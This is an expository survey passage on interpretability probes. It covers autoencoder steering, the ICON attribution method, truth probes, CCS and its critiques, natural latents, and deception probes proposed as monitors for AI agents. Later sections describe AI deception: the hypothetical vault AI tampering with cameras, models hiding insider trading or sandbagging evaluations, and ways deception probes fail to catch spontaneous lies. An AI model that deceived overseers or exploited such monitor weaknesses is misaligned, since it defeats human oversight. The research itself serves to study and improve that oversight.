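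This might suggest that changing a feature would change only one concept. To test that, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest training activation, and used separate probes to measure how the model's last layer changed. These probes were trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and each was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others.

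Steering usually increased the intended concept, but it also changed several others. The selectivity score is the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on the values of all the other concepts. The averages were:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
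| ReLU (the simplest type) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the most active features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.25 means the unintended effects together were four times as large as the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other values, so each was on average about half the size of the intended effect. Some individual features scored much higher, above 1.

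The correlation in the training sentences cannot be the main reason for these side effects, since they were already large at a correlation of 0.1 and did not consistently get worse at 0.9. The language models may have learned associations between the concepts from their original training text. The measurement may also have produced part of the effect. Setting a feature to five times its maximum pushes the activations far outside the range on which the final probes were accurate, so those probes may have responded to the distortion.

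The correlation did sometimes show up in the text the models wrote. When one autoencoder was trained on uncorrelated sentences, its "positive" feature made Pythia-70M produce repetitive text about the importance of a process. When all the science sentences in training had been positive, the corresponding feature made Pythia-70M write about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system. Mueller and colleagues give only a few such examples, but a feature that merges the two concepts would be likely to cause this kind of error.

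They also steered with two features at once, and the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one feature raises the science score by 2 and the positive sentiment score by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 2, then together they raise science by 2.5 and positive sentiment by 3. These features act independently of each other even though each one changes both concepts, so independence does not show that each feature controls only one concept. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probes, instead of by correlation, made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

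### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Auditors also commonly use probes to check image classifiers for shortcuts. A skin-cancer classifier, for example, might rely on the ruler that doctors often place next to a suspicious mole. Because rulers correlate with melanoma, a probe can partly decode "ruler" from a late layer even if the classifier detects only melanoma. An auditor who sees this result may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the ruler.

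Rane and colleagues ask instead what share of a layer's variance each concept explains when all the concepts are considered together. Their method, ICON, treats the outcome that the network predicts as one more concept. It works as follows:

1. Scale every concept and every unit in the layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of units that have the largest covariance with each other, with both lists of weights scaled to length 1. The standard technique for this is partial least squares. Call each such pair a component.
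3. Subtract what the component accounts for and repeat on the remainder, until a new component contributes less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The components are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added.
4. Within each component, rank the concepts by squared weight. Predict the component's activation from the highest-ranked concept alone, then add the other concepts one at a time. Credit each concept with the extra variance that it explains.
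5. Add up each concept's credit over all the components and divide by the layer's total variance. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

The fourth step decides what happens to variance that two concepts share. Take a single unit h with variance 1 that responds to two concepts, A and B, which also have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8:

h = 0.5 A + 0.25 B + noise

The variance that A and B explain together is

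0.5² + 0.25² + 2(0.5)(0.25)(0.8) = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.20 = 0.5125

The last term, 0.20, exists only because A and B are correlated, and it belongs to neither of them alone. The unit correlates with A at 0.70 and with B at 0.65, so ICON ranks A first. Several other rules are in use, and each divides the same variance differently:

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| ICON: A first, then what B adds | 0.49 | 0.02 |
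| B first, then what A adds | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Shapley: the average of both orders | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Partial R²: only what each adds to the other | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Marginal R²: what each explains alone | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The first three rules account for the full 0.5125. Partial R² leaves 0.40 unassigned, and marginal R² counts 0.40 twice. No amount of data can determine which rule is right, because all five describe the same unit and the same correlation. Rane and colleagues say that shared variance is not identifiable and describe their rule as a convention, chosen to avoid false alarms when screening a network for shortcuts.

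The convention has drawbacks when both concepts matter. If someone set A and B independently, A would account for four times as much variance as B, but ICON gives A about 22 times as much credit. The credits also depend on which concept has the higher correlation, and the two correlations can be close. If a sample happened to give correlations of 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, then B would get a credit of 0.49 and A would get 0.02.

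Ordinary regression can identify the effects themselves, 0.5 and 0.25, as long as the correlation is below 1, the relationship is linear and no relevant variable is missing. In practice, it is hard to estimate such effects for thousands of units and dozens of correlated concepts from a few hundred images.

### Simulated images with known answers

To test the method, Rane and colleagues used a simulator called ToyBrains, which draws small images from 16 attributes that control the position, colour and intensity of shapes. They defined 100 concepts, 15 of which influence the image. Two of those 15 also influence the outcome, which makes them confounders. The other 85 concepts do not affect the image, but 60 of them are correlated with one of the 15 that do, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

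The researchers trained 90 networks to predict the outcome, varying the strength of the confounders, the size of the networks and their random starting points. They calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that would result from setting that concept on purpose. Then they gave every method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is the fraction of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts:

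| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and an influential concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and 1.0 to 1.2 with ICON. The probe scores rose because a probe can use the influential concept to predict an irrelevant one that is correlated with it. If a layer encodes the influential concept perfectly and the correlation is 0.6, the probe can predict 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the irrelevant concept.

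Rane and colleagues point out that probe scores are not shares of variance, so part of the probes' error in this test comes from a difference in scale. Marginal and partial R² are fairer comparisons. Partial R² also did not give irrelevant concepts more credit as the correlation rose. But it was noisy, and at the layer before the output it needed about 5,000 images to match the error that ICON reached with about 250. ICON's advantage over partial R² therefore seems to be mostly that it works better with small samples, which is still valuable in medicine, where labelled images are scarce.

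The simulation also suited ICON's rule of giving all the shared variance to the strongest contributor. Rane and colleagues sampled the influential concepts independently of one another, so in most groups of correlated concepts only one affected the image, and the rule is correct for those groups. The main exception was the outcome, which stood in for an attribute the methods could not observe and was correlated with the confounders. The rule would do worst when two influential concepts are correlated with each other, like A and B above, but the simulation did not include this case.

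### Artifacts in skin-cancer images

The researchers then trained ten classifiers on about 25,000 photographs of skin conditions. For each classifier, they inserted a microscope lens into a different percentage of the melanoma images, from 0 to 90%. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more the classifiers relied on it. At 90%, it accounted for 7 percentage points of accuracy. At the output layer, the lens's share of the variance that ICON could explain rose from about 0 to 43%.

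In the harder test, Rane and colleagues used the classifier trained only on images without the lens. Since it could not have learned the shortcut, they took the lens's true importance in the last two layers to be zero. They tested it on image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's importance score for the lens was below 1% in every set, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12%.

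Two methods based on concept activation vectors gave the lens substantial importance. These methods score a concept by how much the output changes when activations move along the concept's direction. One takes the direction from a trained classifier, and the other uses a difference of means. In a similar test with a timestamp that appeared in no training images, the difference-of-means score stayed at about 9%, the classifier-based score varied between 0.5% and 11%, and ICON again stayed below 1%. In both tests, using a pattern (the difference of means) instead of a filter (the classifier's direction) did not prevent the false alarm.

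ICON's result is most informative at the lowest correlation. At 0.30, the lens and melanoma share only 9% of their variance, so a lens that mattered would have had plenty of unshared variance to explain. At 0.94 they share 88%, and ICON's rule assigns the shared part to melanoma whenever melanoma is the stronger contributor, so a low score for the lens is partly a result of the rule. The test of whether ICON finds a real shortcut used only images with a correlation of 0.30, so it is unclear whether ICON would detect moderate reliance on the lens when the lens and melanoma nearly always appear together.

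### Brain scans with no known answer

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks that make predictions from brain scans, using 30 concepts such as sex, income and scanner settings. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, which had a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking. A linear probe also gave importance to body mass index, a history of addiction and binge drinking itself. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

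This is good evidence that the network had used sex or something closely tied to it, but it does not show which. The network could have used head size, for example, which was not among the concepts. Men have larger heads on average, so balancing the data by sex would also have removed most of the usefulness of head size.

The other network predicted people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to actual age and less than 1% to other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and several other concepts. To check these results, the researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and tried to build a test set for each in which it was unrelated to age. A network that used the concept as a substitute for age should make larger errors on that test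 set. They were able to build test sets for six of the concepts, and the average error changed by less than 0.07 years on each.

Employment status, which the probe ranked highest after age, was one of the two concepts they could not test in this way. The youngest age group, for example, contained no retired people. A second test, which used regression to remove what age and the other seven concepts could predict, found no significant link between employment status and the network's output. But when an age group has no retired people to compare with the rest, the result for that group depends on how the regression model extrapolates from other age groups.

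## Truth probes in language models

Rane and colleagues could compare the age network's output with people's real ages, but nobody has a comparable record of which statements a language model represents as true. The available labels only record what people know to be true.

### Two reporters with the same training answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its best-known form. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan the system considers, a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the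 tampering somewhere in its calculations, and the task is to extract that information.

The obvious approach is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal calculations. The training examples come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

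| Situation | Camera shows the diamond | Diamond is there | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft (training) | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Hidden tampering (later) | Yes | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so they have the same loss, and more examples of the same kind would not separate them. If the people labelling the examples sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. Extra cameras and sensors would help if they failed independently, but a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool them all at once.

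Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if it has one plausible counterexample. They use the human simulator as a counterexample without claiming that training would produce it. Their standard is much stricter than that of most research on probes, and a method that fails it could still work on most networks.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The human simulator is a risk because people supply the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without those answers. Their idea was that whatever a model represents as true should obey some basic logic, and that few other features in the model would. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

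1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other false, but the method doesn't need to know which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the constant difference between the two words.
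4. Fit a linear probe whose output is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
5. Choose the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. An uninformative probe that always returned 0.5 would also have zero consistency loss, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

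| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To answer a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says yes if the result is above 0.5.

A probe that gets every question wrong also has a loss of zero. The medical tests had the same problem, since the data could not show which group was ill. Burns and colleagues decided which probe output meant "true" by choosing the option with the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could determine this without labels.

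"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. The averages exclude one model that had been trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression, which was trained with labels, unlike CCS, reached 83.7%.

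In one test of the CCS probe, each new question followed a series of wrongly answered ones. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was therefore not just predicting the model's output. The test doesn't show whether it was reading the model's knowledge or some other feature that happened to match the right answers.

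### Why other features reach the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions a river. Consider a probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is (h − h)² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe's total loss is therefore zero, even though it only detects whether a question mentions a river. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be turned into another with exactly the same loss that classifies the questions in any chosen way.

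"Mentions a river" can pass when it is combined with the answer, because the combination flips between the two texts of a pair. Let v be +1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text, and let r be +1 if the question mentions a river and −1 otherwise. The product r·v flips whenever v does, since r is the same in both texts. A probe that read "mentions a river" directly would return 1 and 1 for pairs that mention one, and their loss would be 2.

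Truth has the same form. A text is true when a·v = +1, where a is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. "Are cats mammals? No" has a = +1 and v = −1, so it is false. The loss rewards any product of v with a property of the question, and the correct answer is only one such property.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A product is not a weighted sum of its factors, so a linear probe can read r·v only if the network has already computed the product and represents it along its own direction. Commenters on an online post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued that large language models often do this, because it lets later layers calculate any logical combination of the two factors. If half the questions mention a river, the product averages zero within the "Yes" texts and within the "No" texts,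 so step 3 of the method would remove the direction for v but leave the product.

### Random words and other people's opinions

The experiments suggest the commenters are right. Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, then added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained 50 probes from different random starting points. The probes identified sentiment well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

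The next experiment replaced the randomly inserted words with something more likely to appear in real datasets. The prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. For an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, the result was this clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, example answers in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts but did relatively well on other topics.

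Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in their second experiment may detect only whether two words in the prompt match, which is a simpler explanation than that it reads Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which variable the probe reads.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would imply if they were independent. This is only weak evidence that either had found knowledge, since both used the same contrast pairs and both seem to follow whichever feature is most prominent in them. The prompt affects which feature that is. On a set of questions about common misconceptions,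 an instruction to interpret each question literally made the Chinchilla probes more accurate, though this shouldn't change what a model knows.

In 2022, a year before this critique, Burns had argued that even if several features satisfied the loss, they would be few enough for researchers to list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude them. Even if the list were short, researchers would still have to choose which feature on it represents the model's knowledge.

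The evidence for this second argument is thin so far. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues report looking for cases where CCS found the beliefs of a political group and getting only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them still put the chance that their hypothesis is right at 90 to 95%, and one put it at 75%. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and about 70% confident that the same is true of consistency-based methods in general. They say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates.

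A defender can also argue empirically that truth is usually the most prominent feature, which is compatible with both theorems. Burns and colleagues did find that the top principal component often worked well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a method meant to make the claim true more often. Step 3 removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, but the next most obvious one need not be knowledge. The method therefore sorts the examples into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters are the banana prompts and the shed prompts, the banana product has the same value for every "Yes" text in a cluster, so subtracting the average removes it. This relies on the distraction being what forms the clusters, because if they followed the correct answer instead, the same step would remove truth.

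### Truth and polarity

Training on labels solved the problem in these experiments. Logistic regression worked well throughout because the random words were unrelated to the labels. But in many truth datasets, the labels are inherently related to something besides truth.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for true and false affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. To explain this failure, we can code truth t as +1 for true and −1 for false, and polarity p as +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

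| Statement | t | p | t·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the two affirmative rows, the columns for t and t·p are identical, so no amount of affirmative data can distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. The product t·p is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A probe that only detects that "Paris" and "France" go together could therefore look like a perfect truth probe on affirmative sentences.

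Over all four rows, t and t·p are uncorrelated. More generally, t² is always 1, so the product of t and t·p is just p. If true and false statements are equally common within each polarity, the correlation between t and t·p is the average of p, which is

1 − 2 × (share of negated statements)

With 10% negated statements the correlation is 0.8, and with 50% it is zero.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used this idea to explain the earlier failure. They modelled the activation for a statement as

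h = (average for the topic) + t g + t p k

where g is a general truth direction and k is a polarity-sensitive one. For affirmative statements the last two terms add up to t(g + k), so the data determine only the sum of the directions, as with the two concepts that always occurred together. For negated statements they add up to t(g − k). A dataset with both kinds determines g and k separately.

"Truth is Universal" fitted its model to layer 12 activations of LLaMA3-8B on statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. The general direction g separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On a topic left out of the training data, g still worked for both kinds of statement, while k had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The direction g also worked on German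 statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. The paper reports a similar two-dimensional truth subspace in models from several other families.

The formula also predicts how badly a probe trained only on affirmative statements will do. A difference-of-means probe reads along g + k. When a negated statement changes from false to true, the activation moves by 2(g − k), and the probe's readout changes by

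2(g − k)'(g + k) = 2(|g|² − |k|²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than k, ranks false ones above true ones if k is longer, and cannot tell them apart if g and k are equally long.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) observed all three cases in different layers of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, k explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about 33% each. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. If so, the model may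 first compute whether the city and country match and then apply the "not" a few layers later.

### More variables that travel with truth

Balancing polarity removes one confound. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for others. One of the probes they tested was a truth probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, as in the work of Bürger and colleagues. They built three test sets for Llama 3.3 70B in which truth and another variable point in opposite directions:

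- Likelihood: the prompt rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to produce the false answer than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]".

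| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, plain statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Same data, in chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Chat format, with instructions to answer wrongly added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AUROCs in the first column are good evidence that the truth probe does not simply track how likely a text is. In the last column, the probe ranks the wrong answer above the correct one about 93% of the time. A property like "this is an acceptable response" would fit its training data as well as truth does, since a false statement is normally not an acceptable response. The mismatch between plain statements and chats doesn't explain the failure, because the chat version of the probe fails too.

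The third probe was trained with extra examples in which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer but the label still follows the facts. In these examples, the true answer breaks the instruction and is less likely than the wrong one. Like negated statements, they separate truth from properties that coincided with it in the earlier training data. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores are not very surprising, since they designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The new probe also did best when models played characters who deny basic facts, which is more informative because its training data contained no such situation.

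This remedy works only for the variables that someone has thought of. The number of kinds of example needed also doubles with each yes-or-no confound, so a dataset with every combination of truth and ten such confounds would need 2,048.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

A probe that detects truth in general should also work on statements very different from its training data. Findings from 2025 and 2026 differ on how often this happens. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect whether a model has answered correctly transfer between tasks that require recalling facts, but often fail on other tasks, and that probes for different tasks have nearly disjoint sets of weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more positive results, with probes trained on simple statements generalising to logical transformations of them and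 to question answering, although Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to question answering as weaker.

Disjoint weights are not strong evidence by themselves that probes read different variables, because probes for the same variable can point in different directions. The failures to transfer are stronger evidence.

Poulis and colleagues suspected that difficulty was the cause, so they varied it while keeping the subject the same. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on easier counting statements, with only two cities, didn't help much, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on them directly. Similarly, probes trained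 on one-step sums failed on sums with two or three steps.

The 0.82 suggests the model had at least partly worked out the answers. But Poulis and colleagues did not check what the model would answer, so some of the apparent failure could be the model miscounting. The harder statements are also longer, a confound they acknowledge.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to others that work in only one. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: truth by definition, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any of the five worked on the others. The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two further datasets, one in which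 the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and one in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person.

To predict which probes transfer, they compared the directions with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂ and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

w₁'Σw₂ / √(w₁'Σw₁ · w₂'Σw₂)

The correlation between two probes' readouts on the test data explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. The 98% figure is close to a mathematical necessity, because the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, and any other probe whose readouts correlate strongly with it must also do well. Still, the result confirms that the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing.

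Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and they take its good performance on every domain as proof that a general truth direction exists. But the probe could also perform well by combining features that are each specific to one domain. Suppose that unit 1 varies only with the truth of factual statements and unit 2 only with whether the model is flattering the user. The sum of the two units would work in both domains even if nothing in the network represented truth in general. Transfer to a domain that the probe never trained on is better evidence of a common variable, and the probes for the five basic kinds of truth do transfer in this way.

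In the dishonest-person dataset, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie because the user has asked for falsehoods. These labels are the reverse of those for ordinary facts, so a probe that scores well on both can't simply be detecting whether a statement is true. It could be detecting whether the statement is what the user expects, which is close to the compliance variable that confounded the truth probe in the test with brackets.

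Some statements are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that probes trained only on true and false statements often classify such statements as one or the other with high confidence. A linear probe scores every input, and training it on two classes gives no reason to expect a third class to score in the middle. The confidence loss in CCS builds in this problem by rewarding the probe for treating every statement as definitely true or definitely false. The paper also found that the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method influenced the models' behaviour but did not generalise well enough to meet the paper's criteria.

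### Natural latents

Most of these results describe ways a probe can find the wrong variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when one observer can be sure that another observer's hidden variables contain a particular variable, without knowing what those hidden variables are.

They consider two observers who make the same predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The theory uses two conditions:

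- Mediation: once the hidden variable is fixed, X1 and X2 are independent. This is conditional independence under another name.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X2 alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and two well-separated portions share no other information.

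The central theorem is that if one observer's variable L is redundant and the other observer's variable M is a mediator, then M determines L. Suppose M did not determine L. Then for some value of M, L could still take two values. Because L is redundant, we could tell which value it had from either X1 or X2 alone. X1 and X2 would therefore still be related with M fixed, so M would not be a mediator.

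Any two natural latents for the same X1 and X2 therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information even if their names and scales differ. The conditions are also necessary, because the other observer might use X1 or X2 itself as the hidden variable. Each counts as a mediator, since nothing can be related to a variable once that variable is fixed. So an observer with a mediating variable can guarantee a translation only if X1 and X2 each determine that variable.

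Both results still hold with small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent once the bias is fixed, so the bias is a mediator. Let L be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. By the theorem, any mediator determines L to within about 0.12 bits. If an observer had never heard of bias and described the coin by how its metal is distributed, that description would still determine L almost every time.

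The coin's bias is an approximate natural latent because each batch gives almost the same estimate of it. The majority side is redundant but does not mediate, because the two counts of heads remain correlated even when we know that heads was the majority in both batches. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces high counts in both.

This answers the uniqueness question without requiring labels. But two observables don't always have a natural latent, and an exact one is rare. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and explains everything the two have in common. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the observers still have to work out which word refers to which variable.

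The natural latent may also not be the variable that people care about. For example, two medical tests might always agree because both react to an infection and to a harmless antibody. The natural latent is then "infected or has the antibody". Infection alone is not redundant, because it can't be determined from either test. Similarly, in the shared-error model from earlier, each readout approximately determines s + c, the signal plus the shared error, but not s alone.

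For a language model, X1 and X2 might be the activations for a statement and for its German translation. If each reveals whether the statement is true, any mediator determines truth. But each also reveals the topic, the polarity and probably how likely the statement is. The theorem also applies to those variables, so it gives no reason to prefer truth over them.

The theorem is even harder to apply to the vault, because it requires the person and the predictor to make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and they differ on the complicated plans that people can't follow. Even if they did agree, and X1 and X2 were the camera and an alarm under the diamond, whether the diamond is there would be redundant only as long as both instruments worked. Christiano and colleagues were asking about the plans that defeat the instruments.

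## Deception probes and whether combining them adds evidence

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model misleads someone, whereas a truth probe sorts statements into true and false. A model that repeats a common misconception, for example, says something false without deceiving anyone. Researchers propose deception probes as monitors for AI agents, whose users often see only the agent's own account of what it did. Because a single probe makes many mistakes, some researchers suggest combining several, though this helps less if the probes make the same mistakes.

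### Instruction pairs

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it into a chat as the model's reply, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to pretend to be honest, and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be deceptive.
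3. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which prompt the model received.

The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement because the end usually determines whether the statement is true, so the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on an evaluation.

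No training example contains a lie that the model chose to tell. The labels record whether the prompt told the model to deceive, so deception and the instruction to deceive occur together in every example, and the data determine only the sum of their directions. If the model writes its own answers, style can also become a confound, because a model told to deceive may write in a different tone.

Each statement appears under both prompts, so its topic cannot predict the label. But every example is a plain statement of fact, so the training data doesn't determine how the probe will score fiction or role-play. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

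### Detecting the prompt or the lie

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) 1,000 factual questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a deceptive one. Probes on the last token of each answer separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. But the models still gave the correct answer in 29 to 41% of the examples with the deceptive prompt, so those examples may not involve deception.

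The probes did equally well on these examples. The AUROC was 1.000 when the 27-billion-parameter model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999. So the probes did not detect whether the model carried out the deception. They may have detected an intention to deceive, which the model sometimes failed to act on, or just the instruction to deceive. Kumar thinks the instruction is the more likely explanation, but says that settling the question would require examples of deception without one.

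*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a different detector. Its overall AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one, across both instructed lies, which the model told after an instruction to deceive, and spontaneous lies, which it told without one. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. The overall score can be high despite this failure when most of the lies are instructed. For example, if 88% were instructed and the detector ranked those perfectly but guessed on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94.

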